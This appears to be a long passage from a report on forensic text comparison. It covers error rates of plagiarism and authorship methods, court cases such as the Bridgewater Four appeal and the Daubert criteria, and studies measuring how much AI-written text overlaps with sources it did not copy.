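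Bär and colleagues' program did much better on these answers than on news. It caught 55 of the 57 derived answers and wrongly flagged one of the 38 independent ones. Simple three-word overlap was nearly as good, classifying 93.7% of the answers correctly. On the METER news stories, three-word overlap classified 68.4% correctly, which is worse than the 71.5% from calling every story derived.

| Test | Derived texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
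|---|---|---|---|
| METER court stories, combined measures | 90% | 40% | 2.2 |
| METER stories with a single possible source | 83% | 28% | 3.0 |
| Answers rewritten from Wikipedia | 96% | 3% | 37 |

The bottom two rows come from the same researchers, who trained the program separately on each collection and chose different measures for each. The likelihood ratio is about twelve times as high for the Wikipedia answers as for the news stories. One likely reason is that independent news stories share an event and its quotations, while independent answers to a textbook question share only a subject.

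The likelihood ratio of 37 is also very uncertain because it depends on a single false positive among 38 answers. A test with an actual false-positive rate of 12% would produce at most one false positive in 38 answers about one time in twenty, and its likelihood ratio would be about 8.

Readers had trouble telling the categories apart even in texts of known origin. Bär and colleagues gave three people the original instructions and asked them to judge how much each answer had reused. Agreement beyond chance was 0.56 for independent answers and 0.53 for cut-and-paste ones, but only 0.34 for light revision and 0.28 for heavy revision. Ten of the program's 15 errors in the four-way task also involved these last two categories. Confusing light with heavy revision did not count as an error when the program only had to separate derived answers from independent ones.

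A larger collection comes from PAN, which runs public competitions in plagiarism detection and authorship analysis. For its 2010 plagiarism competition, paid online workers paraphrased passages from old books. Bär and colleagues tested their program on 7,859 pairs of passages from this collection and reached an F1 score of 0.852. The program accepted 90% of the pairs labelled as good paraphrases and 20% of the rest.

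That 20% is not a false-positive rate for copying, because the collection was meant for recognising good paraphrases and its negative examples include near-duplicates and passages in which a worker had just swapped words automatically. Those texts do derive from the original, so a program that flagged them would have correctly detected derivation even though the label counts it as an error. Turell and Rosso want developers to test plagiarism software on real forensic cases as well as on texts made to order. The copying in real cases would be more realistic, but someone would still have to establish independently which texts were copied.

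### Testing methods that identify authors

Researchers have tested authorship analysis, which aims to determine who wrote a text, more thoroughly than methods for detecting whether one text derives from another. *Who Wrote This?* presents it as a model for other forensic sciences because it emphasizes validity and measured error rates. Turell and Rosso, however, describe most forensic comparison of written texts in practice as unsystematic and unreliable.

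An overall success rate can hide wide variation. Wright's study of Enron emails matched batches of emails to the right employee 64% of the time, but the rate ranged from 20.5% for the smallest batches, which held 2% of an employee's emails, to 93% for the largest, which held 20%. It also varied between employees, from 87% for one to only 8% for another. The amount of text doesn't fully explain this, because an employee whose batches had the second-fewest emails had a success rate of 84%.

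The best phrase length also depended on the amount of text. With the smallest batches, two-word phrases identified the author about 1% of the time and six-word phrases 38%. With the largest batches, two-word phrases succeeded 95% of the time and six-word phrases 88%.

Wright considers 64% too low for forensic casework. His test was also easier than a real case in one respect, because the true author was always among the 176 candidates. The method picks the most similar candidate, so it would have named someone even if an outsider had written the emails. The test therefore doesn't provide the false-positive rate an investigator would need when the author might be missing from the list.

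Choosing one favourable result can also make a method look better. In *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, Johnson and Wright studied a single Enron employee, the lawyer James Derrick, and reported success rates as high as 100%. In Wright's larger study, which covered several batch sizes and phrase lengths, the method identified Derrick in 67% of 250 tests. A court or an auditor would need to know the success rate to expect on texts like those in the case, rather than the maximum.

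Authorship verification means determining whether the same person wrote two documents. Juola's protocol for this compares a disputed document with one by the suspected author and with others by ten unrelated authors. It ranks the eleven authors by similarity to the disputed document in five separate analyses, which use vocabulary, word lengths, four-character strings, the 50 most frequent words, and punctuation. The protocol then adds up the suspected author's five ranks and calculates the probability of such a good total occurring by chance. If that probability is below 5%, the protocol reports strong indications of the same author.

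On a collection of blogs, the protocol gave that verdict for 74% of about 4,000 pairs by the same author and 19% of about 4,000 pairs by different authors. The calculation implies 5% for different authors, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 15, but the actual ratio was about 4. The calculation assumes that the five analyses are independent, and the results on the blogs show that they are not.

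### Matching the test to the case

*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* sets out two requirements for testing a forensic method. The test must reproduce the conditions of the case, and it must use data relevant to that case. If a disputed text is a product review about cosmetics and the suspect's known writing is about films, the test should compare people's writing across those two subjects. The experiment with unsuitable reference texts, described earlier, concerned the second requirement, and another experiment in the same paper concerned the first.

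It used 1,776 pairs of Amazon reviews by the same author and 1,776 by different authors for each combination of topics. Each review was about 700 to 800 words long. The system compared how often the reviews used 140 very common words and punctuation marks, and turned the result into a likelihood ratio. Scoring these ratios requires more than counting right and wrong answers, because a wrong ratio of 1,000 is far more misleading than a wrong ratio of 2. The study used the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

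$$C_{llr}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum covers the $N_s$ pairs by the same author and the second covers the $N_d$ pairs by different authors. A likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the same author adds a penalty of about 6.7 if the pair is by different authors, but only 0.014 if it is by the same author. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gave a ratio of 1, which provides no information, would score 1.

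| Topics of the two reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Beauty products; films and television | 0.78 |
| Groceries; mobile phones | 0.66 |
| Household goods; electronics | 0.53 |
| Any topics, chosen at random | 0.64 |

Suppose the real case involves beauty products and films. A laboratory that tested its system on household goods and electronics would report a cost of 0.53, which would make the system look much more informative than it would be in the case. Testing on a random mixture of topics gives 0.64, which doesn't solve the problem. Broad testing shows how a method performs on average, but a particular case may be harder or easier.

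Texts can differ in more than topic. The paper also mentions genre, formality, the writer's emotional state and the intended reader. It leaves open how to decide which of these matter in a given case and how much relevant data is enough. An investigator can't reproduce every condition, but some mismatches are easy to spot. For example, a laboratory examining a handwritten letter shouldn't validate its method on social media posts.

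### Testing the whole procedure

Grant proposes that forensic linguists validate protocols for answering the questions that arise in cases, instead of validating systems or general approaches. A system might be a program that scores similarity. A protocol would also cover how the analyst chooses the texts and comparisons and draws a conclusion from the scores. Each of these steps can introduce errors even if the program works perfectly.

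The disagreement over error rates in other forensic sciences supports his proposal. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president argued that a method needs published estimates of how often it declares a match between samples from different sources and how often it recognises samples from the same source. The US Department of Justice replied that no single error rate fits every use of a method. Errors in fingerprint comparison, for example, depend on the quality of the print, the detail it contains, and whether someone selected the suspect's print because it looked similar. Wright's success rates on text varied in a similar way, from 8% to 87% for different people.

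The Department's objection justifies more specific tests, but it doesn't excuse analysts from testing. Researchers can specify the length and type of text a protocol is for, then measure its errors on texts of that kind. Grant adds that validation is necessary but not always sufficient. He cites forensic scientists who want experts to be able to explain their opinions to a jury, which even a well-tested program doesn't allow if it gives no reasons.

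Analysts can be biased without knowing it. Grant describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners prints that the same examiners had judged in earlier cases, this time with a story suggesting the opposite answer. By Grant's account, the examiners contradicted their original judgment in two thirds of the cases. He concludes that honesty and effort can't remove such biases, so the procedure has to limit them. For instance, a fingerprint examiner rarely needs to know the story behind a print, and so shouldn't be told it.

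Grant learned this partly from his own work. On 12 August 2004, the Metropolitan Police told him that they had arrested a high-value terrorist and would have to release him within 40 hours unless they could prove he had written a certain document. Grant recruited colleagues and fully briefed two of them by telephone. He knew the case could launch his career. He later wrote that he had compromised the analysis before it began. The team knew what the police hoped to prove before reading the document.

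Grant points to work by Argamon showing that apparently objective computer methods for identifying authorship depend on a series of expert judgments. An analyst has to choose the features, the comparison texts and the threshold. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the disputed text can unintentionally arrive at the expected answer.

### From authorship to derivation

The same precautions apply to tests of copying. An auditor who suspects that an AI took its account of a trial from a particular newspaper should also compare the newspaper's account with others written by people who had not read that newspaper. The auditor should choose the measure and threshold beforehand. If people judge the resemblance, they should see the suspected source among similar documents, without knowing which one is suspected.

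The error rates of authorship methods can't be carried over in the same way. If one person wrote two emails independently, matching them is correct for authorship but a false positive for derivation. A tabloid story rewritten from agency copy has a different author but shares text with its source, so matching the two is correct for derivation and wrong for authorship. The 19% rate for Juola's protocol is the chance of mistaking one blogger for another, and it doesn't measure how often two bloggers would appear to have copied from each other.

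The methods also measure different features of a text. The system that compared Amazon reviews used common words because they reveal little about the topic, so it would ignore a secret name such as "Vantage Tripod", which could be the best evidence of a leak. In the test with Wikipedia answers, measures of style did poorly on their own. The best had an F1 score of 0.296, compared with 0.683 for shared two-word phrases.

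METER and the Wikipedia answers do address derivation, but the false-positive rates on them range from 3% to 40%, depending on the material and the program. Humans wrote all of these texts, and a language model asked to report a hearing or explain dynamic programming may choose predictable wording more often than they did. An auditor therefore needs to measure the rate again on text that models wrote without access to the source.

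## Casework and the courts

Researchers running a controlled test know how each text was produced, but a court has only the disputed texts and competing accounts of why they match. At the trial that depended on Patrick Molloy's disputed confession, both sides agreed that two police documents shared much of their wording, and each argued that the match supported its case.

### The Bridgewater Four

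On 19 September 1978, someone shot and killed Carl Bridgewater, a 13-year-old newspaper boy, at Yew Tree Farm in Wordsley, England, according to the appeal judgment (BAILII, 1997). A jury convicted four men over the killing: Molloy, James Robinson, Michael Hickey and Vincent Hickey. Coulthard writes that the convictions rested solely on a confession that Molloy later retracted. Molloy admitted saying most of the words, but claimed that the police had abused him first and that an officer had stood behind him and told him what to say.

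The police supported the confession with the interview record, which Molloy said they had made up from the confession. The prosecution argued that the shared wording made both documents reliable, because Molloy had described the events twice in nearly the same words. The defence took the shared wording as a sign that the police had invented the interview record. Britain had no practising forensic linguists at the time, so the lawyers and the jury had to work out for themselves what the match meant.

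Coulthard thinks the prosecution relied on the common but mistaken beliefs that people describe the same events in the same words on different occasions and that they can remember wording exactly. He cites a 1984 study by Hjelmquist in which people recalled at most 5% of the wording of a five-minute conversation they had just taken part in. For a later appeal in Scotland, the psychologist Brian Clifford tested people's memory of a single 24-word utterance, and most could repeat no more than 30% to 40% of it exactly. The defence used his result to challenge police officers who said they had independently remembered the same words, some of them for over an hour.

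These experiments make it unlikely that Molloy repeated a long passage word for word from memory. But they don't measure how much wording a suspect repeats when he tells police the same story twice in quick succession. The best control would be recordings of people who answer questions about an event and then dictate a statement about it. Coulthard says that anyone who records a person telling a story twice will see the wording change, but he gives no figures.

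Neither side needed to raise another possibility, that the interview was genuine and an officer read Molloy's earlier answers back to him while he dictated the statement. One document would then derive from the other, as Coulthard argues, even though nobody had invented the interview. The case therefore depended on which document was copied from the other, as well as on whether any copying took place.

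For the appeal, an analyst compared the vocabulary of the two documents and found that every word of Molloy's statement also occurred in the interview record. The statement's single-word containment in the record was therefore 1, the highest possible score. Coulthard had seen that much overlap only once before, when two students handed in the same essay. But the score does not show which document was derived from the other. Officers would have produced this overlap if they had turned the statement into an interview by adding questions, and they could also have produced it by condensing a real interview into a statement.

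To work out the direction, Coulthard relied on questions that fit poorly with the answers around them, such as "Who said what?" In a real interview, a question usually picks up something from the previous answer. Someone writing questions for existing answers has to lead into the next answer, and may forget to follow from the last one. In one exchange, the officer asks what the others were doing, and the answer, "the three of them were still in the room", gives their location instead. When asked "What happened then?", Molloy describes his feelings rather than an event, replying that he was appalled and felt sick.

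In another example, Molloy's statement mentions "the body of the boy" and continues with "He". In the record, the officer asks about "the boy's body" and Molloy answers that "he was on the settee", where Coulthard would expect "it". This is weak evidence, since many people would call a dead child "he". Frightened or evasive suspects also answer questions that nobody asked. Coulthard has no count of how often such misfits occur in genuine interviews, which would be needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. The misfits are still better evidence of the direction of copying than the shared words, because an interview built around existing answers should contain more of them than a real one.

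The court never heard this analysis. Coulthard says the Crown conceded the appeal shortly before it was due, after document and handwriting analysts found new evidence. Molloy had said that the police tricked him into confessing by showing him a statement from Vincent Hickey. University of Exeter's *Vincent Hickey*, a record of the case, describes that statement as probably forged. An electrostatic test can reveal the dents that writing leaves in the sheet of paper underneath. The Independent reported that the test showed someone had written the Hickey statement on paper lying directly on top of Molloy's confession.

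A hearing still took place in April 1997. Wynn Davies (1997) reported in *Bridgewater appeal is told of forged evidence* that an expert witness for the Crown agreed that the false statement was almost certainly the work of police officers. The witness also agreed that an officer would have had to write down Molloy's confession unusually fast to match the times marked on it.

This evidence makes it more plausible that the police also invented the interview, because it shows that some officers in the case were willing to forge evidence. But it concerns a different forgery, and it didn't test whether the interview record came from the confession. The judges also didn't have to decide who killed Carl Bridgewater, because an appeal court considers only whether a conviction is safe, according to the summary in *Regina v Hickey, Hickey, Robinson, Molloy*. The defence won the appeal, but that doesn't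 show that Coulthard's method gave the correct answer.

### The Robert Brown appeal

Coulthard dealt with a similar dispute in the appeal of Robert Brown. Brown said his supposed statement was really a conversation in which an officer asked questions and he answered "Yes". He accepted that a separate interview had taken place, but said that nobody took notes and that the police made up the record later. The statement and the interview record both contained the sentences "I asked her if I could carry her bags" and "I picked something up like an ornament".

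Coulthard planned to use search-engine counts to show the judges that even ordinary sentences seldom recur. He picked the phrase "For reasons we will give later in the day" from a newspaper item on the presiding judge, Lord Justice Rose. A Google search returned seven pages with the phrase, all reporting the same remark by Rose. The barrister who had called Coulthard as a witness described the presentation as whimsical and left it out. The judges accepted Coulthard's other linguistic evidence and allowed the appeal, so the result doesn't show how a court would weigh a single shared sentence.

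The demonstration would also have left a gap in the argument. It suggests that unrelated speakers rarely produce the same sentence, but the police claimed that both of Brown's documents recorded one man describing one event. Search counts also go out of date once a case becomes known. When Coulthard repeated his search for the sentence about the bags in 2006, he found two pages, one reproducing Brown's confession and the other containing his own article.

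### What a decided case can show

A case can test a method only if someone establishes the truth without using that method. A confession may not meet this condition, because the method's results may have prompted it. *Who Wrote This?*, by the law professor Janet Ainsworth and Patrick Juola, describes two letters that the linguist Robert Leonard compared, one anonymous and one from an identified writer. Both repeated a verb in consecutive sentences for ironic effect, and both sometimes shortened "cannot" to "can't" but never "I am" to "I'm". The police confronted the suspect with this analysis, and he confessed. His confession supports Leonard's conclusion, but the analysis helped to produce it. Molloy also confessed after the police showed him a document, which was probably forged.

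In another of their examples, two students claimed to have written the same paper, and a professor asked Ainsworth for advice. One student admitted plagiarism before anyone analysed the text, so the case didn't test any method of analysis. A researcher could still use it as a test by giving the paper and other work by both students to analysts who don't know the outcome.

Sometimes an analysis proves less than it seems to. Between 1978 and 1995 the Unabomber posted bombs to people in the United States, many of them at universities and airlines. After his manifesto was published, a man recognised "cool-headed logician" in it as a phrase his brother used. The FBI compared the manifesto with papers from the brother's cabin and found many shared expressions. A linguist working for the defence objected that twelve of them, such as "clearly" and "on the other hand", would be expected in any text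 that argues a case. The FBI searched the web and found about 3 million documents that contained at least one of the twelve. Only 69 contained all twelve, and every one was a copy of the manifesto.

Coulthard calls this a massive rejection of the objection. But the manifesto is 35,000 words long, and a text of that length is far more likely than a normal web page to include any given twelve expressions. The FBI would have learned more by searching other arguments of about the same length. If many of those had also contained all twelve, the linguist would have been right.

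Experts who agree on whose handwriting a document is in may still disagree about who composed it. Liu (2019) describes such a dispute in *In re Masters*, written for the Supreme Court of California. A jury had convicted Jarvis Masters, a prisoner, of taking part in the murder of a prison officer. A handwriting expert confirmed that Masters had handwritten at least some of the notes about the murder. The main prosecution witness, Rufus Willis, declared in 2001 that Masters had merely copied two of the notes. In 2002 he declared that he had never lied at the trial.

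Leonard also gave evidence in this case. He compared two documents from the trial, including a report on the murder, with 14 documents by Masters. He thought it more likely than not that someone other than Masters had composed the two. The court nevertheless accepted most of the findings of the referee it had appointed to hear the evidence, and rejected Masters's challenge.

Masters's style would differ if he had copied another person's words, but it might also differ because he was writing a report on a murder. Comparing the report with the original would give much more direct evidence of copying, but Leonard was comparing it with Masters's other texts. An auditor is in the same position if an AI's answer contains a passage that doesn't sound like the model and nobody can find a source for it.

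### One email and two possible authors

In *On Admissible Linguistic Evidence*, Coulthard (2013) describes his work on an English case in unusual detail, with the names changed. Someone had sent a disputed email from the account of Stephen Goggin, a salesman at a software company. It said the company was "under attack" and denied rumours about its accounts. Coulthard could search about 190,000 emails and other texts. He concluded that the wording fitted the chief executive, Tim Widdowson, but not Goggin.

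Goggin had taken notes during an earlier telephone briefing, which Coulthard attributes to Widdowson. The table shows where else six expressions from the disputed email occur.

| Expression in the disputed email | Goggin's other emails | Goggin's notes of the briefing | Widdowson's emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | no | yes | yes |
| recognise, with revenue | no | yes | yes |
| disgruntled, with employee | no | yes | yes |
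| peddle, with rumour | no | no | yes |
| fully expensed | no | no | yes |
| strictly private and confidential | no | no | yes |

Coulthard took the overlap with the notes as a strong sign that the person who briefed Goggin also wrote the email. But Goggin could have written the email himself, with his notes in front of him. The first three expressions would then have come from Widdowson through the notes, so they would not show who wrote the email. The last three are better evidence that Goggin did not write it, because they are missing from his notes, though he could have heard some of them on the phone and not written them down.

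The email's subject also complicates the comparison. Widdowson was an accountant and often wrote about revenue. Goggin's other emails never mention recognising revenue, but this may be because he seldom had to discuss it. The most useful comparison would be with emails in which Goggin answered questions about the company's accounts.

Coulthard also thought that Widdowson had dictated the email to an assistant who had access to Goggin's account. The email contained misspellings such as "currenltly", "becase" and "rhumours". Goggin's emails from that period had no such mistakes, but the assistant's minutes were full of them. She swapped, dropped, doubled and added letters, as the writer of the email had. However, many bad typists do the same, and none of the misspellings that Coulthard lists from her minutes appears in the email.

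After the trial, Coulthard regretted not telling the court how common the expressions were. A lawyer could have said that his analysis depended too much on his own credibility. He went back to seven months of emails, 1,234 from Widdowson and 3,150 from Goggin, and adjusted the counts for the difference in volume. He assigned an expression to one man if that man accounted for at least 75% of its use. He assigned nineteen expressions in the disputed email to Widdowson and three to Goggin.

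This is an improvement because other people can repeat it. But eight of Widdowson's nineteen expressions rest on a single use in seven months. If he had not written "coming days" that one time, it would not be on the list. Several of the expressions also belong to the same story about rumours and disgruntled employees, so the nineteen are not independent pieces of evidence. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and Coulthard was waiting to testify again when he published the article.

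Verdicts like these would be a poor basis for estimating an error rate, even if there were hundreds of them. Ainsworth and Juola cite the 2016 report by the US president's science advisers, which warned that error rates have to come from tests with known answers, not from casework. Chaski (2013), in *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification*, criticizes linguists who offer long experience as a qualification, writing that having worked on many cases "simply means that a person has been hired a lot".

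### What judges ask of an expert

US federal courts require the trial judge to decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough to put before a jury. The Supreme Court listed the main considerations in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993:

1. whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
2. whether other experts have reviewed it for publication
3. its known or potential error rate
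4. whether there are standards that control how an expert applies it
5. whether the relevant experts generally accept it

In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the court extended this kind of review to technical and other specialised knowledge. A linguist therefore can't avoid questions about reliability by saying the work isn't science.

Selznick reports in *Forensic Linguistics* (2024) that American courts regularly admit linguists' evidence on translation, dialect and the similarity of trademarks, but have been inconsistent about evidence on who wrote a text. Some judges go through the Daubert factors and others don't, and this doesn't depend on whether the linguist counts features with a computer or relies on close reading. Some state courts don't follow Daubert, but Selznick doesn't think this explains the inconsistency.

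Selznick proposes applying Daubert to linguists who work with computers and the more flexible approach of Kumho Tire to those who rely on close reading. She argues that the two kinds of analysis are useful under different conditions. This makes some sense for short texts, because Coulthard says methods based on very common words don't work on a single short email. But the proposal could have the odd result that a linguist who had measured her error rate would have to defend it in court, while a colleague who had never measured one might face easier questions.

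In 2004, Coulthard wrote that courts in Britain and Australia looked at the expert more than the method. Australia's Evidence Act of 1995 allows an opinion from someone with specialised knowledge based on "training, study or experience", if the opinion rests wholly or substantially on that knowledge. The rule makes it easier for a linguist to testify, but it doesn't require the linguist to tell the jury how often the method is wrong.

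The contrast was never complete. Coulthard mentions a ruling about method in Northern Ireland, where a court stopped accepting identifications of speakers by ear alone, without acoustic measurements. In 2013 he still considered the American criteria more rigorous, especially on error rates, but he expected Britain to adopt something similar. Legal experts at an American workshop told him that a US court would probably allow most of his evidence about the disputed email, but no American judge had ruled on it.

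### Does Coulthard's method pass?

Coulthard argued in 2004 that his methods met the Daubert criteria, but the four he listed leave out the existence of standards that control how an expert applies a method. That criterion is hard for his methods to meet. He says that shared wording can be conclusive proof of copying, but that linguists have yet to agree how few shared items are enough. Two linguists could follow his approach, set different thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of texts.

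On testing, he points to work on a large number of cases. He says this work has settled beyond dispute that shared identical items are conclusive evidence against independent writing. That claim is too strong, because independent METER stories about the same event often shared phrases.

His evidence of peer review includes published articles, conference papers and the use of a program called Copycatch Gold in more than 50 universities. The articles count towards this factor. The program's wide use shows that universities find it useful, but a program that sometimes pointed to innocent students could still be useful if teachers checked the results.

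Coulthard admits that the error rate is the hardest of the four. He says that plagiarism investigators traditionally err on the side of caution, and that he therefore knows of no errors. But a wrongly accused student may have no way to prove that a resemblance was a coincidence. Suppose that investigators accuse 300 students and that 15 of them, or 5%, are innocent. If each innocent student has a 5% chance of proving it, the probability that nobody ever hears of an error is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%.

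An investigator who accuses only the most blatant copiers will make few false accusations but will miss many people who reworded what they took, and those misses won't appear in the record. Coulthard concedes that the error rate for short strings is untested, and he invites other researchers to agree on a statistical equivalent of "beyond reasonable doubt". A judge applying Daubert would also want that error rate tested before admitting a claim that one short string is conclusive.

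On general acceptance, Coulthard says that linguists as a whole accept that individuals vary in their language and that utterances are unique. Chaski, however, argues that linguistics by definition rejects the idea that each person's language is unique, because language works by being shared. She accepts that people differ, but says nobody has an empirical method for showing that each person's variation is uniquely identifiable. Ainsworth and Juola find the idea of a personal style useful, but agree that no one can prove such a style unique, because that would mean analysing everyone who uses the language.

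This objection weakens claims about authorship more than claims about copying. The claim that only one person could have written a text depends on that person having a distinctive style. An investigator can argue that one text comes from another even if the writers have similar styles, because that argument needs only a passage that two writers would be very unlikely to produce separately.

### The argument over untested experts

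Peter Tiersma and Lawrence Solan, both lawyers and linguists, wrote in 2002 that American courts often welcomed linguists as witnesses but hesitated to let them identify authors. By Coulthard's account, they thought many methods of identifying authors would fail Daubert. Coulthard also cites Solan's view that linguists who rely on how rare a feature is would have considerable difficulty stating an error rate. Some would have to change their methods, while others could act as "tour guides", who point out features of a text and leave the conclusion to the jury.

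A guide of this kind could have helped the Bridgewater jury. Jurors can read two documents, but they may not notice that an officer's question anticipates the next answer. Once a linguist points this out, they can judge the example for themselves. They have more difficulty judging how rare such mismatches are, and a linguist who shows them ten may persuade them that the mismatches must mean something. The linguist therefore still needs a control, even when offering no conclusion.

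Solan later illustrated the problem with two imaginary experts, whom Ainsworth and Juola describe. Lucy uses a computer program that gives the right answer in 88% of tests. Lacy looks for 36 markers of style and is confident in her results, but she has never tried her method on texts whose authors she knows. Lacy could be better than Lucy, particularly if she takes only clear cases, or much worse, and a jury has no way to find out. Selznick quotes Solan's view that experts who rely on intuition are "not provably less reliable" than those who use algorithms. That is true, but a party that calls an expert should have to show that the expert is reliable, which Lacy can't do because she hasn't tested her method.

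If Lucy's method is 88% accurate for both matching and non-matching authors, a match has a likelihood ratio of 88/12, or about 7. With two equally likely suspects, a match means an 88% probability that she has the right one. If there are ten and she tests only one, the probability is about 45%. A juror who hears that her method is 88% accurate could easily think the probability is 88% in the second case too.

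Chaski's answer is that linguists should develop a method outside litigation and test it on texts of known origin that are as short, messy and ungrammatical as the ones in real cases. The tests should also establish how much text the method needs, so that an expert can refuse a case with too little. An expert who follows a fixed procedure has less room to adjust the analysis to suit the client.

One of Chaski's examples shows how an apparently personal habit can have a mechanical cause. In the Van Wyk case, the typed documents contained "don;t" and the handwritten ones "don't". An FBI agent treated the semicolon as a unique marker of the writer's style. Chaski attributes it to the keyboard, because typewriter users had to press shift to get an apostrophe and novices often forgot. A court would have needed to know how many inexperienced typists made the same mistake on that kind of machine.

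Chaski has a stake in this debate because she developed one of the computational methods she recommends. Her results varied as widely as Wright's. In one experiment, three measures of punctuation distinguished pairs of writers with an average accuracy of about 80%, but accuracy was 100% for one pair and 47% for another. Her requirements are sensible even for someone who prefers another method, because they would reveal this variation before a trial.

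Ainsworth and Juola believe that authorship analysis already meets the standard. They point to public competitions whose organisers hide the answers until every team has submitted its results, so no team can adjust its analysis towards a known answer. Everyone can also see which methods failed. In 2017 the professional association of forensic linguists invited traditional analysts to take part in such an exercise, but the results were still unpublished when Ainsworth and Juola wrote.

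They add that a lack of testing doesn't prove a method wrong. They insist on tests because bad forensic evidence has done harm. Of 2,169 exonerations in an American register of wrongful convictions, 398 involved unreliable forensic evidence. But the competitions they describe test methods for identifying a text's author, and courts that hear a claim of copying would need similar competitions for methods that detect whether one text was derived from another.

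### When a chatbot may have written the text

Language models make it harder to apply error rates from older tests. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, argues that experts can no longer assume that one person wrote a document without machine help. A writer can ask a model to disguise their style or imitate someone else's. Two witnesses could ask the same chatbot to tidy up their separate statements and get back some of the same sentences. A court that followed Coulthard's reasoning might conclude that one witness had copied the other, or that both had copied a third document.

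Some institutions try to settle such questions with software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Mikros reports high false-positive rates for people who write in English as a second language. This is a problem under Daubert because a single overall error rate would hide the difference between groups. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written texts, 2% of texts by native speakers and 20% of texts by non-native speakers. A flag would have a likelihood ratio of 45 for a native speaker and 4.5 for a non-native speaker. An expert who quoted 45 for a non-native speaker would overstate the strength of the evidence tenfold.

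Mikros also describes ways to fool detectors, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters from another alphabet. He recommends that developers measure errors across different populations and design their tools to give reasons as well as a verdict. Reasons would let a defendant challenge a particular feature. Molloy's prosecutors also gave the jury a reason for the match, but reasons wouldn't make up for a missing error rate.

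A detector of AI-written text cannot help decide whether an AI used forbidden information, because even a perfect detector would flag the output either way. Everyone in such a dispute already knows that an AI wrote the output, and they disagree about where its content came from.

Experts may also use language models for the analysis. Mikros describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which a model attributed film reviews and blog posts to one of ten candidate writers with about 85% accuracy. Such texts are widely available online, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. A court would need to know how accurate the model is on private letters or emails that were not in that data. The expert would also have to record the exact model and instructions used, because an error rate measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next.

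## How much AI text matches texts it did not copy

Before calling a match suspicious, an auditor needs to know how much an AI's writing matches texts it did not copy. One way to measure this is to compare each AI text with the wrong source. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this as a side check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of why recent research papers use "rather than" so often. They took 400 real papers about language processing, half from 2019 and half from 2026, and had three OpenAI models write a new paper from each title and abstract. The models did not see the rest of the original paper, so shared wording outside the abstract could mean they had memorized the paper in training.

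The researchers calculated the share of each AI paper's 13-word runs that appeared in the body of the original, excluding runs that were also in the abstract. They then repeated the calculation with a different paper from the same collection in place of the original. This mismatched-source baseline estimates how much two papers overlap just because they belong to the same field and use its stock phrases.

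The AI papers shared no 13-word runs with the mismatched papers. In first drafts, they shared between 0.01% and 0.27% of their runs with their own sources, depending on the model and the year. The figure was 0.03% for GPT-6-sol and the 2019 papers, or about two runs in a 5,900-word paper. A single shared passage of 14 words would produce both runs. The longest shared passages were entries from reference lists, the titles the models had been given, and one widely reported table of statistics.

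A little overlap with the right source and none with the wrong one does not establish memorization, because the mismatched paper is usually about something else and cites different work. This baseline has the same weakness as the randomly paired answers that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. GPT-4o's drafts for 2026 papers are a stricter control in the study's data, because the model came out in 2024 and cannot have trained on those papers. Even so, 0.08% of the runs in its drafts, about one per paper, occurred in the 2026 sources. The model had only the title, the abstract and general knowledge of the field.

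Zamaraeva and colleagues ran the same check on three Claude models and three versions of an open model, Tülu 3. The first drafts of all nine models overlapped more with the 2019 papers than with the 2026 ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 0.06% and 0.02%. Memorization would produce such a difference, because the 2019 papers were probably in the models' training data. However, the text of the 2019 papers came from PDFs and that of the 2026 papers from source files. Line breaks and hyphens in the PDF text could have kept the filter from recognising phrases from the abstract. The researchers explain GPT-4o's higher score this way, and they conclude that the models did not reproduce the papers. The differences are too small to matter much here, but an auditor relying on such a comparison should prepare both sets of texts the same way.

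### Overlap within a large collection

A 13-word match with one particular paper is unlikely to be a coincidence. Matches with a whole training set are much easier to find, even for text that no model wrote. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) measured how often test text repeated training text in a collection of Polish texts printed before 1918. Kocur checked this because the paper studies Chorus, a module that gives a language model lookup tables of two-token and three-token sequences, and such tables might help most on repeated passages.

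The test text came from documents held out of training. Kocur first removed near-identical documents and moved any held-out document into the training set if at least half of its five-word sequences appeared there. Kocur then searched all 6.69 billion tokens of training text for the 13-token and 50-token sequences in 8,192 test passages of 1,024 tokens each. Despite the filtering, 11.0% of the 13-token sequences and 1.0% of the 50-token sequences appeared in the training text.

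People wrote and printed both sets of texts before language models existed, so no model produced these matches by copying. Some may come from people copying, since Kocur mentions reprints as a source of repeated text. A model that wrote exactly as these people did would match the training text just as often, so finding 11% of its 13-token sequences in the training data would not be evidence of memorization.

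These sequences contain far fewer words than tokens, because Kocur's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens and breaks many words into pieces. The collection has about 3.1 billion words, or roughly 2.2 tokens per word, so 13 tokens are about six words and 50 tokens are about 23. Extraction studies often use a threshold of 50 tokens, which is typically 150 to 200 characters in English text.

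The independence assumption fails badly even for six-word runs. With the same illustrative 1% chance that two random words agree, the earlier formula for accidental matches predicts that about 0.3% of six-word runs would match somewhere in 3.1 billion words. The actual figure is 11%, more than 30 times as high. Different assumptions about Polish vocabulary would change the prediction, but the formula would still not account for quotations, reprints and set phrases.

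Of the 8,192 passages, each about 470 words long, 1,759 (21%) contained at least one 50-token match, and 83% contained at least one 13-token match. An auditor who treated any 50-token match as proof that a model had memorized its training data would therefore have accused a model of copying in about a fifth of the passages.

### How often chatbots reproduce web text

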